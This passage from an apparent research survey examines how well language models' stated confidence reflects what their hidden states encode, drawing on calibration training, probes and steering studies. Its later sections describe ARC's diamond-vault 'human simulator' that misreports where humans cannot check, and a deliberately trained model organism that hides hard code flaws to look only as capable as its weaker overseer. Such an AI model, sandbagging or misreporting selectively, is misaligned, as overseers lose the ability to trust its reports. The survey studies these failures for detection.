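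When a model has to answer questions as well as state its confidence, the reward needs a second part. A method called RLCR, introduced by Mehul Damani and colleagues in 2025, uses the reward

R = y − (r − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (r − p)².

The best report is r = p, and the reward for accurate reporting increases with p, so the model also has an incentive to answer correctly. Without the first y, the model could get the maximum reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0.

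Using the log score in the second part would create a different problem. An answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.193, even if the model reported its confidence accurately. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get a reward of 0, so the model would get a higher expected reward by answering falsely than by guessing.

RLCR can improve calibration without improving discrimination. When Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*). The trained model succeeded 39.1 percent less often on a hard problem set than on an easier one, yet its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

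They trace this failure to the reports the model gave before training. In three models they examined, fewer than 5 percent of the responses had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only the reports that a model tries. If the model chooses a confidence value with probability π, the value has an expected reward of u, and the average expected reward is J, then the training signal for that value is

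π(u − J).

A value that the model writes once in a thousand responses gets a very weak training signal, even if it would be the ideal report. So if retraining fails to raise DSC, the model may still have the information, because it may hardly ever have produced the reports that would express it during training.

Wang and colleagues address this by adding a training stage that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the share of correct answers and that answer's own outcome. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target value. Starting from this stage improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods. The stage also gives the model many more graded answers, so it may have taught the model new cues as well as making its existing information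 easier to express.

### Teaching a model to report what a probe reads

A more direct approach is to train the model to report information that a probe finds in its hidden states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* calls this probe-guided self-distillation. Qwen3-14B wrote 20 answers to each training question from TriviaQA, each with its reasoning and a stated confidence. A probe then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers replaced the stated confidence with the probe's estimate, removed examples in which the wording no longer matched the number, and trained a new model on 10,000 of the edited answers.

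The new model started from the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. After training, it stated its confidence as text and needed no probe.

| Version | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original, isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Retrained, confidence unchanged | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
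| Retrained on share of correct answers | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Retrained on probe estimates | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The "other sets" are the three collections of factual questions on which isotonic regression had transferred poorly. Training on the probe's estimates reduced the ECE on these sets from 0.542 to 0.113. It also raised AUROC from 0.715 to 0.783, which recalibration could not have done. Training on the same kind of answers with the original confidence values had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the probe's estimates.

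When the researchers trained the original chat model instead of the base version, AUROC still rose to 0.926 on TriviaQA and 0.774 on the other sets. Accuracy stayed at 72.9 percent and 25.8 percent, respectively, so better answers do not explain the rise in AUROC.

The experiment also included a separate classifier that predicted correctness from simple cues: the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probabilities. It beat the original model's verbalized confidence on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.858, but was slightly worse on the other sets, with 0.697. These cues therefore cannot account for the retrained model's improvement on other questions. The comparison did not test cues such as the obscurity of the person in the question, which might carry over better.

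Another result supports the view that the information was already in the model. The share of correct answers among the samples estimated the model's chance of success more accurately than the probe did, yet it produced a worse student. When the researchers combined the two methods, students that learned the probe's ranking with the sample shares' values had an ECE of 0.145 on the other sets, compared with 0.233 for students that learned the sample shares' ranking with the probe's values. The researchers suggest that a student can learn the probe's ranking because the hidden states contain it, whereas some of the variation in the sample shares is not reflected in those states, so the student can only memorize it.

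The probe's estimates depend only on the original model's hidden states, so any information they contain that the reports lack must have been present before retraining. The probe learned from labelled answers how that information relates to correctness, so the result does not show that the original model used it to judge its own answers. ConfTuner, which trains the stated confidence directly on outcomes with a version of the Brier score, reached an even higher AUROC of 0.815 on the other sets. It may have found information that the linear probe missed, or learned additional cues from the labels.

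Neither the probe nor the retrained model detected firm misconceptions. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, the probe's estimate still averaged 0.67, and the retrained model's confidence also stayed high.

Hedna and colleagues tried a similar approach without telling the models which answers were right, so the models had much less opportunity to learn new cues about their errors. They trained four small models to move their verbalized confidence towards their own normalized P(True), updating them on 6 to 26 percent of a stream of 2,000 questions.

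| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score after | Brier score of constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.251 | 0.223 |

ECE fell sharply in all four models, but AUROC rose only in Llama 3.2-3B. The P(True) signal had an AUROC between 0.650 and 0.718, so the verbalized reports left out most of its information about which answers were right. After training, Gemma and Phi still scored worse than they would have by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer.

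## Comparing reports with probes of the hidden state

A probe can make predictions for the same cases a model has reported on, without changing the model. If the probe's predictions have higher discrimination (DSC) than the reports, the hidden states contained information about the outcomes that the reports left out. In most studies that compared the two, the probe scored better. Part of its lead usually comes from better calibration, and the rest may reflect what the probe learned from its labels as well as what the model knew.

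### What the difference measures

If both sets of predictions cover the same cases, uncertainty (UNC) cancels and the probe's lead in the Brier score has two parts:

score of reports − score of probe
= (MCB of reports − MCB of probe)
+ (DSC of probe − DSC of reports).

Recalibrating the reports could remove their miscalibration (MCB), so only the second bracket reflects a difference in information. Suppose a probe correctly predicts 0.9 and 0.1 for the two halves of the running example. It scores 0.162 better than the informed model, which reports 0.9 and 0.67, entirely because that model is miscalibrated. It also scores 0.16 better than the silent model, which always reports 0.5, but that gap is entirely a difference in discrimination.

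Adding the probe's prediction to the report raises DSC by at least the probe's DSC minus the report's, because someone who has both predictions can discriminate at least as well as someone who has only the probe's. The increase can be larger than this difference. In the earlier example, two scores each had a DSC of 0.0625, so the difference was 0, but together they had a DSC of 0.125. The full hidden state may contain still more information that the probe fails to extract.

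The comparison also has to meet four conditions:

1. Both sets of predictions cover the same cases, so cases without a readable report need the same treatment in both.
2. The researcher fits the probe and chooses its layer on cases outside the test.
3. The probe reads a hidden state that the model computed before it began its report.
4. The same method estimates both DSC values, and it does not merge reports that carry different information. Ten equal bins can do this to verbalized confidence, which often falls almost entirely between 90 and 100.

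Even then, some of the difference may come from random error in the reports, which a probe's output does not have. Averaging several reports for each case would show how much.

### How much of the lead is information

In an early study, *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked why probes were often more accurate than the models' own outputs. Some researchers had interpreted these disagreements as a kind of lying. Liu and colleagues compared linear probes with the token probabilities of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of binary questions. The probe was more accurate in all six comparisons, by less than one percentage point in one and by more than 20 in another.

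They attributed much of this advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. They called a disagreement "deception" only when the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and they did not claim that the model intended to deceive. Such cases were common in only one question set, where the probe also made many errors. In most other disagreements, the probe or the model was uncertain.

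A weighted average of the model's and the probe's predictions was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six comparisons. For GPT-J on science questions, the model's accuracy was 84.1 percent, the probe's 88.6 percent and the combination's 90.5 percent. The model's output therefore contained information the probe had missed, and evaluating the two separately would understate how accurate they could be together.

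*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports the complete Brier split for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets, ten times per question, and gave a confidence from 1 to 100 with each answer. A linear probe read the hidden state after the model had finished reasoning but before it wrote the answer. The researchers fitted the probe on TriviaQA training questions and used it unchanged on the other three sets. Each arrow in the table goes from the value for verbalized confidence to the value for the probe.

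| Model and question set | UNC | MCB | DSC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.194 → 0.197 | 0.052 → 0.001 | 0.059 → 0.116 | 0.184 → 0.081 |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 0.207 → 0.196 | 0.297 → 0.000 | 0.040 → 0.098 | 0.455 → 0.097 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 0.249 → 0.246 | 0.207 → 0.009 | 0.023 → 0.077 | 0.416 → 0.177 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 0.067 → 0.061 | 0.480 → 0.019 | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.532 → 0.076 |
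| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.216 → 0.218 | 0.068 → 0.000 | 0.018 → 0.112 | 0.263 → 0.105 |
| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 0.170 → 0.164 | 0.413 → 0.001 | 0.016 → 0.075 | 0.564 → 0.091 |
| Ministral, NQ-open | 0.238 → 0.234 | 0.268 → 0.021 | 0.013 → 0.066 | 0.490 → 0.188 |
| Ministral, SimpleQA | 0.059 → 0.059 | 0.612 → 0.058 | 0.000 → 0.001 | 0.671 → 0.116 |

On TriviaQA, more than half of the probe's lead comes from the extra information it carries. For Qwen, DSC is 30 percent of UNC for verbalized confidence and 59 percent for the probe. For Ministral, the figures are 8 and 51 percent. On EntityQuestions and NQ-open, the DSC differences are between 0.053 and 0.059, similar to Qwen's on TriviaQA, but the total lead is much larger because the reports are far too confident. For Qwen on EntityQuestions, 0.297 of the 0.358 improvement comes from lower miscalibration.

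Qwen answered only 6.6 percent of the difficult factual questions in SimpleQA correctly. The probe scored 0.076, which is much better than the 0.532 for verbalized confidence but worse than the score of about 0.062 that a constant report of 6.6 percent would have received. Either the hidden states contained little information about which answers were right, or the probe, which was fitted on questions that the model usually got right, could not find that information here.

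This comparison meets the first condition only approximately. Only 72 percent of Qwen's NQ-open answers had a readable confidence, while the probe could score all of them, so UNC differs between the two sources. The binning is also imperfect. For verbalized confidence, the sum of the three terms exceeds the Brier score by up to 0.017, which the study attributes to differences between reports in the same bin.

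Neither problem seems large enough to remove the probe's lead on TriviaQA. After isotonic regression, Qwen's verbalized confidence had a Brier score of 0.128 on that dataset. Since UNC was 0.194, the verbalized confidence must have had a DSC of at least 0.066, which is slightly above the binned estimate of 0.059 but well below the probe's 0.116. The probe also had a higher AUROC on NQ-open (0.826 against 0.705), and AUROC doesn't require bins.

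In forecasting, a probe can outperform a model's verbalized confidence through better calibration alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. The probe combined hidden states from many tokens of the model's reasoning. The probe and verbalized confidence had nearly identical AUROCs (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for verbalized confidence. Forecasts stated at about 0.93 were right 70 percent of the time, and those stated at about 0.75 were right 44 percent of the time. Recalibration could correct this kind of overconfidence without access to the hidden states.

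They also tested two general-purpose models that had no special forecasting training.

| Model | AUROC, reports | AUROC, probe | ECE, reports | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Here the probes also ranked the forecasts better. Some of this advantage could be due to leakage, because the models sometimes wrote an answer or a probability during their reasoning, and a probe could detect it. Without these cases, the AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95 percent interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so only the GLM-4.5-Air result is clear evidence of extra information.

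A probe can also lead almost entirely through information. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on 842 questions for which all three were available.

| Signal | ECE | MCB | DSC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbalized confidence and the probe have nearly the same ECE, but the probe's DSC is 0.020 higher. The researchers had calibrated the signals separately for each cell (a combination of model and question set), which left little miscalibration.

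That calibration can also create discrimination. If a model is right 10 percent of the time in one cell and 50 percent in another of the same size, calibrating a useless signal in each cell turns it into reports of 0.1 and 0.5, with a DSC of 0.04. Across the full test data, calibration raised the correlation between verbalized confidence and the probe's output from 0.086 to 0.83, mostly because both signals then reflected how difficult each cell was. The DSC values in the table therefore probably include some information that came from the researchers. This should affect the differences between signals less, since all of them were calibrated the same way.

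### Other reports from the same model

When a probe outperforms one kind of report, the information missing from that report may still be accessible from outside the model. In the data from Ghosh and colleagues, agreement among ten sampled answers had a higher DSC than the probe, and measuring it doesn't require access to the hidden state. Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as producing one.

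Asking a different question may also improve a model's reports. *Beyond Confidence* asked 12 models to rate their effort, ability and other aspects of their work on 38 tasks, alongside their confidence. On the easier tasks, using the rating that worked best for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open models. On harder tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. Choosing the best of several ratings after seeing the results exaggerates such gains somewhat, but effort and ability outperformed confidence in most settings. A probe that beats verbalized confidence by a similar margin may be finding information the model would have reported if asked a better question.

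Gekhman and colleagues accounted for this possibility by comparing their probe with the best of three scores based on token probabilities. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and calculated K, the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scored higher.

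P(True) was always the best of the three output scores, but the probe ranked more pairs correctly in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The probe's share of correctly ranked pairs was on average 40 percent higher in relative terms, with a gap of 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. The paper's definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible score based on the output, and the experiments tested only three. A classifier trained on all three output scores with the same labels might have closed part of the gap.

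The practical gain was smaller. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest gave an average accuracy of 23.7 percent, compared with 22.0 percent for the most frequent answer and 21.2 percent for the model's ordinary answer. At least one sampled answer was correct for 44.3 percent of the questions, so for many questions the probe ranked a wrong answer first when a correct one was available.

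### Can a hidden state contain more than the prompt?

There is a general objection to interpreting a probe's success as the model's knowledge. Everything in a hidden state comes from the prompt and from any text the model has already written. If x is all of that text, h the hidden state and y the outcome, then

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x),

where I is mutual information. This is the data processing inequality, which states that no calculation can add information about y to the data it starts from. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply it to BERT, an early language model. They prove that BERT's representation of a sentence contains no more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always get different representations, it contains exactly as much.

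A high value of I(y; h) can't be what we mean by a model's knowledge. A network with random weights would usually also give different prompts different hidden states. By this measure, those states would contain all the information that the prompts contain about whether the statements in them are true, even though the network had learned nothing.

Pimentel and colleagues suggest measuring a gain over a baseline instead. If c(h) is a simpler description computed from the representation, the gain is

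I(y; h) − I(y; c(h)) = I(y; h | c(h)),

the information that the representation adds for someone who already has the simpler description. When the report is a function of the hidden state and we use it as c(h), this gain is exactly the loss between hidden state and report under the log score. They used the identity of each word as their baseline. For the task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, BERT's representations gave higher estimates than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. A probe could label most words correctly without using anything BERT had worked out from the rest of the sentence.

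Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, answer the objection by limiting what the reader of the data can compute. An encrypted message contains the same information as its plain text in Shannon's sense, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text, so decryption increases the usable information for that reader.

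They make this precise by choosing a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H(y | x) be the lowest expected log penalty that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees x, and H(y) the lowest when it sees nothing. The usable information is

I(x → y) = H(y) − H(y | x).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it is UNC minus the best log score that a predictor in V can achieve, so it corresponds to the DSC available to a reader limited to V. Processing x can raise this quantity. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

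A dataset might contain statements that place Paris or Rome in France or Italy, with all four combinations equally common. Each of the four names then appears equally often in true and false statements, so a logistic regression given only which words occur would report 0.5 for every statement and have a DSC of 0. A model that has learned some geography may compute a number that is high when city and country match. A linear probe could read that number and reach a DSC of 0.25, the maximum. The information was already in the text, but the model's computation made it accessible to a linear classifier.

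Researchers should therefore compare a probe with a similarly simple predictor that takes the text as input. Linear probes are a reasonable choice of V because a model's later layers also compute weighted sums of the hidden state, so they can probably access information that a linear probe can read.

### The model's knowledge or the probe's

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to Pimentel and colleagues, many prefer simple probes because a complex one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a false choice. Every probe gives a lower limit on the information in the hidden state, so they recommend the best-performing probe, which gives the closest estimate. This is the right way to estimate how well the outcome could be predicted, but a powerful probe makes it harder to credit the model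 with knowledge, because the probe may have learned more of the task itself.

A probe is trained on labels, which gives it an advantage over untrained reports. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on questions with correct answers, its answers were more accurate than a probe of the original model on two of the three question sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points, and less accurate on the third, by 1.7 points. Comparing DSC removes part of the probe's advantage, because DSC is calculated after the best possible recalibration of the reports. But a probe can also use its labels to learn which features of a question go with errors, which recalibration cannot do.

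#### Comparing the probe with the words of the question

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the words of a question are enough to predict if a model's ten sampled answers will vary more than usual in meaning. They compared probes that read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, with a classifier that saw only which words the question contained, weighted by how rare they were. The probes did not have to predict whether the model's answer would be correct.

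On factual questions, the probes started to work early, on average about 7 percent of the way through the layers. At the first layer where the probe reached the required AUROC of 0.65, the word classifier did better than the probe in 12 of 24 cells and tied in another. Nine of those 12 were among the 11 cells with factual questions. In those nine, the probe's early success isn't evidence that the model had already recalled anything, because the words alone were enough to predict at least as well which questions would get inconsistent answers.

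The probes did better in later layers. At each cell's best layer, their AUROC was higher than the word classifier's by about 0.07 on average for factual questions and 0.15 for mathematics. These margins are somewhat inflated, since the researchers kept only cells in which some layer beat the word classifier, and taking the best of 21 layers favours lucky results. The clearest cases were school arithmetic problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the word classifier was at chance on these (0.495), while the probe reached 0.708 about a third of the way through the layers, so the model had made information accessible that was hard to get from the words.

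This control concerns answer consistency, so its results do not carry over directly to probes trained on correctness, which need the same test. In the forecasting data from Sarfati and colleagues, for example, the forecaster was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the news articles in the prompt contained the correct answer, and about 30 percent of the time when they did not. A probe could score well by detecting whether the articles offered a plausible answer, and a classifier that read only the articles might do the same.

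#### Comparing answers to the same question

A probe can also have a high DSC because it distinguishes questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong, even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tested the second ability separately by calculating AUROC among the ten answers to a single question, using only questions that had received both right and wrong answers.

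| Signal | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.650 | 0.637 |
| How often the model gave the answer | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.596 | 0.544 |

The probe's AUROC over all of Qwen's TriviaQA answers was 0.948. Among answers to the same question, it was 0.743 on TriviaQA and 0.561 on SimpleQA. Most of the probe's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore comes from differences between questions. For choosing between answers to the same question, counting how often the model gives each answer works about as well as the probe. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 32 attempts at each TriviaQA question gave Qwen an accuracy of 77.8 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for choosing the most frequent answer. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9 percent of the questions.

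The DSC difference still stands. The outcome was whether the model's own answer was correct, so information about which questions it can answer is information about that outcome, and the verbalized reports left much of it out. But the result changes what we can say the model knew. It suggests that the hidden states contained information about how familiar or difficult a question was, and gives much weaker evidence that they contained the right answer when the model gave a wrong one.

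The results from Gekhman and colleagues look more favourable because their measure compares only answers to the same question, so question difficulty alone cannot raise it. Several differences between the two experiments may explain the more favourable results. Gekhman and colleagues' probe read the hidden state after the model had processed a proposed answer, and was trained on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. They trained it mainly on questions the model had answered correctly, so that the examples would reflect facts it probably knew. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* read the hidden state before the answer, and its training data mixed easy and hard questions. The candidate answers also differed. Gekhman and colleagues' 1,000 samples include many unlikely answers, which may be easy to reject.

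#### Trying the probe on new subjects

The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* kept most of its discrimination on EntityQuestions, where its DSC was half of UNC. It also ranked answers to mathematics problems better than chance, although with badly calibrated probabilities. A probe that had learned only which kinds of TriviaQA questions are difficult should have done badly on both. On the three other factual question sets, the probe averaged an AUROC of about 0.81, compared with 0.697 for the classifier that used simple cues such as the length of the reasoning.

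Sarfati and colleagues fitted a probe on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, and tested it on problems from two American competitions, the AMC and the AIME. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best signal from the model's output. For a version of the model trained to state its confidence accurately, the probe's lead was smaller, 0.929 against 0.865, and recalibrated verbalized confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe.

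Such transfer makes it less likely that a probe depends on accidental features of its training questions, but it can't rule out cues that different subjects share. For instance, rare names may predict errors in every set of factual questions. We would therefore have to run the same transfer test on a text classifier before we could attribute the difference to the model.

### Changing the hidden state

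These controls concern what a probe can read. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the hidden state, as in the umbrella example.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, combined probes with such changes in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In separate prompts, they asked a model only to solve a problem or only to state how confident it was that it could solve it. They fitted one linear probe to predict how often the model would be right over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence.

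Both probes worked, but their weights pointed in almost unrelated directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two lists of weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, and that it is poorly calibrated because it fails to read out what it encodes.

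A cosine near 0 is weaker evidence than it may appear, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles. The predictions of two probes can also be strongly correlated even when their weights are at right angles. For example, if two numbers in the hidden state have a correlation of 0.9 across questions and each probe reads only one of them, the cosine between the weights is 0 but the correlation between the predictions is 0.9. Miao and Ungar also compared a set of ten directions for accuracy with a set of ten for confidence, and found them about as far apart as random sets. This makes a shared encoding less likely, but doesn't show how closely the two sets of predictions agree.

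Their next experiment tested whether changing the hidden state changes the stated confidence. They subtracted the average hidden state for low stated confidence from the average for high stated confidence, and added multiples of this difference to the hidden state while the model was writing its confidence. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 64.7 without any change, 23.1 with the largest negative multiple, and 99.0 with the largest positive one. Adding the difference calculated from mathematics problems also shifted the models' stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge.

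Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how strongly to steer the model on each question. This reduced the ECE of Mistral's stated confidence from 0.351 to 0.033, and of Qwen's from 0.360 to 0.107. They measured these errors against the share of 50 attempts that were right, so the values are not directly comparable with an ECE based on single answers. The probe supplied the information about accuracy, and steering put it into the report. A researcher could steer the model towards a text classifier's predictions in the same way. The improvement therefore shows that steering can control the report, but not that the model itself would use its accuracy information.

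A direct test would change the hidden state along the accuracy direction but not along the confidence direction. If the model then skipped more questions, checked its work more often or stated a different confidence, that would be evidence that it uses the information the probe reads. If its behavior stayed the same, the model might not use that information, or it might have a second copy elsewhere that the change did not reach.

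Sarfati and colleagues changed the prompt instead, removing one news article at a time or inserting a misleading one. They compared the resulting change in the model's stated probability with the change in a probe's output. Across 1,792 prompt changes, the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the shifts went in the same direction 84 percent of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article clearly changed the forecast but changed the written reasoning no more than chance variation would. In those cases, the probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast 79 percent of the time.

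The probe therefore responds to evidence that affects the forecast, including some evidence whose influence does not appear in the model's reasoning. But the article could affect the forecast and the probe's output separately. Putting the altered hidden state into a run with the original prompt would show whether the information the probe reads is enough to change the forecast.

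## Eliciting knowledge when no correct labels exist

Miscalibration (MCB) and discrimination (DSC) are measured by comparing reports with known outcomes, and recalibration, retraining and ordinary probes all use labelled cases. If a model knows more than the people overseeing it, they lack correct labels for the questions where they need its help.

### The diamond and the two reporters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), using the example of a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera's view and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good.

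If the predictor forecasts a diamond in the picture because someone will tamper with the camera, it must represent the tampering in some form. To extract this information, developers could add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

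Training the reporter only on scenes that people understand, which is the obvious approach, does not guarantee truthful answers about other scenes, because two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms, for example by looking up what is predicted to be on the pedestal. The human simulator estimates what a person would believe after watching the video. They agree on simple scenes, but if the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is there.

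Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct labels. This would penalize a reporter that imitates the people who were fooled, but not one that reasons better than they do while still using only human concepts. Such a reporter would miss tampering based on physics that no human understands.

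Another idea is to reward varied answers, because the simulator gives the answer "yes" for both a real diamond and a convincing fake. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without tracking the truth. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced the competition, called the problem unsolved in the worst case.

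### Scoring the reporters on human labels

Suppose the diamond is gone in 200 of 1,000 scenes, and people notice in only 100 of those 200. They label the other 900 scenes "still there". Let outcome 1 mean the diamond is gone. The direct translator reports 1 for all 200 thefts and 0 otherwise, while the human simulator reports 1 only for the 100 thefts that people notice.

According to the human labels, the base rate is 0.1 and only half of the translator's reports of 1 are right, so the translator has

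MCB = 0.2(1 − 0.5)² = 0.05
DSC = 0.2(0.5 − 0.1)² + 0.8(0 − 0.1)² = 0.04.

| Reporter | Labels | UNC | MCB | DSC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Human | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Human simulator | Human | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Direct translator | True | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Human simulator | True | 0.160 | 0.011 | 0.071 | 0.100 |

Errors in the labels carry over into the decomposition. Scored against human labels, the translator looks overconfident and poorly informed, although it is right about every scene. The log score would give it an infinite penalty, because it assigns probability 1 to thefts that people label as not having happened.

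Recalibrating or retraining the translator on these labels would make it worse. Recalibration would change its reports of 1 to 0.5, raising its true Brier score from 0 to 0.05, and retraining would make it more like the human simulator. If the predictor's state also indicates which thefts people would notice, a probe fitted on the human labels could reach a DSC of 0.09. This is 0.05 higher than the translator's DSC, and the difference would look like knowledge that the translator was failing to report.

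Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because the simulator can reproduce any systematic error in them. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only if a person is confident that it is wrong, and training a second AI to point out how that person might be mistaken. Suppose this persuades people to withdraw their 100 wrong labels. On the remaining 900 scenes, both reporters have an MCB of 0 and the maximum DSC of 0.099, so the simulator loses its advantage over the translator and the two tie.

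When two reporters fit the training data equally well, the result depends on which one the training procedure tends to find. Christiano and colleagues consider this a more fundamental obstacle than wrong labels. If training already tended towards the translator, it could tolerate a few wrong labels. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to train the translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable.

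### Carrying a correction over to uncheckable questions

An overseer can still decompose scores on questions with trusted answers, fit a correction there, and apply it to questions without them. This works if each report r goes with the same outcome frequency in both sets:

P(y = 1 | r, checkable) = P(y = 1 | r, uncheckable).

The main assumption is that the model distorts its reports in the same way on both sets. The informed model, for example, reports 0.9 for likely statements and 0.67 for unlikely ones. An overseer who learns from checkable statements to replace 0.67 with 0.1 can make the same correction on statements that can't be checked. The Brier score on those statements then falls from 0.252 to 0.09, if likely and unlikely statements are again equally common.

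If the distortion gives different cases the same report, the checkable and uncheckable statements also need a similar mix of cases. Suppose the model always reports 0.9, although some statements have a 90 percent chance of being true and the rest have a 10 percent chance. If the checkable statements are split evenly between the two kinds, half of them are true, and the correction changes every report to 0.5. If only a fifth of the uncheckable statements have the higher chance, 26 percent of them are true, so the corrected report is 0.24 too high even though the model behaves the same way on both sets.

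The main assumption fails when a model misreports only where nobody can check. The human simulator does this in the vault. It is right about all 900 scenes that people judge correctly, so an overseer would learn to leave its reports unchanged, even though it is wrong about the other 100 and has a Brier score of 1 on them. Splitting the data can expose selective inversion on a topic with known outcomes, but these 100 scenes have no correct labels.

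To test methods of extracting knowledge, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave this way in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A "model organism" is a model deliberately trained to have a fault. Theirs was asked to find security flaws in computer code. A weaker model acted as the overseer, and a type of flaw counted as easy if the overseer could usually find it and hard otherwise.

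| Model | Easy flaws reported | Hard flaws reported |
|---|---|---|
| Weak overseer | 91% | 8% |
| Original strong model | 98% | 71% |
| Model organism | 93% | 0% |

In its private reasoning, the model organism named the hard flaws about as often as the original model did, but its reports made it look only about as capable as its overseer. An overseer who measured its reports on easy flaws would find little to correct. Repeated questioning did not recover the hidden answers, but enough further training on unrelated conversations stopped the model from withholding them.

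The model organism is easier to catch than a future model might be. Its written reasoning states the flaws, so anyone allowed to read it could find them. It also learned to withhold particular types of flaw, which is simpler than judging for each piece of code whether the overseer would find the flaw. Finke and colleagues expect future models to be able to do such reasoning without writing it down.

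### Models that err when a name appears

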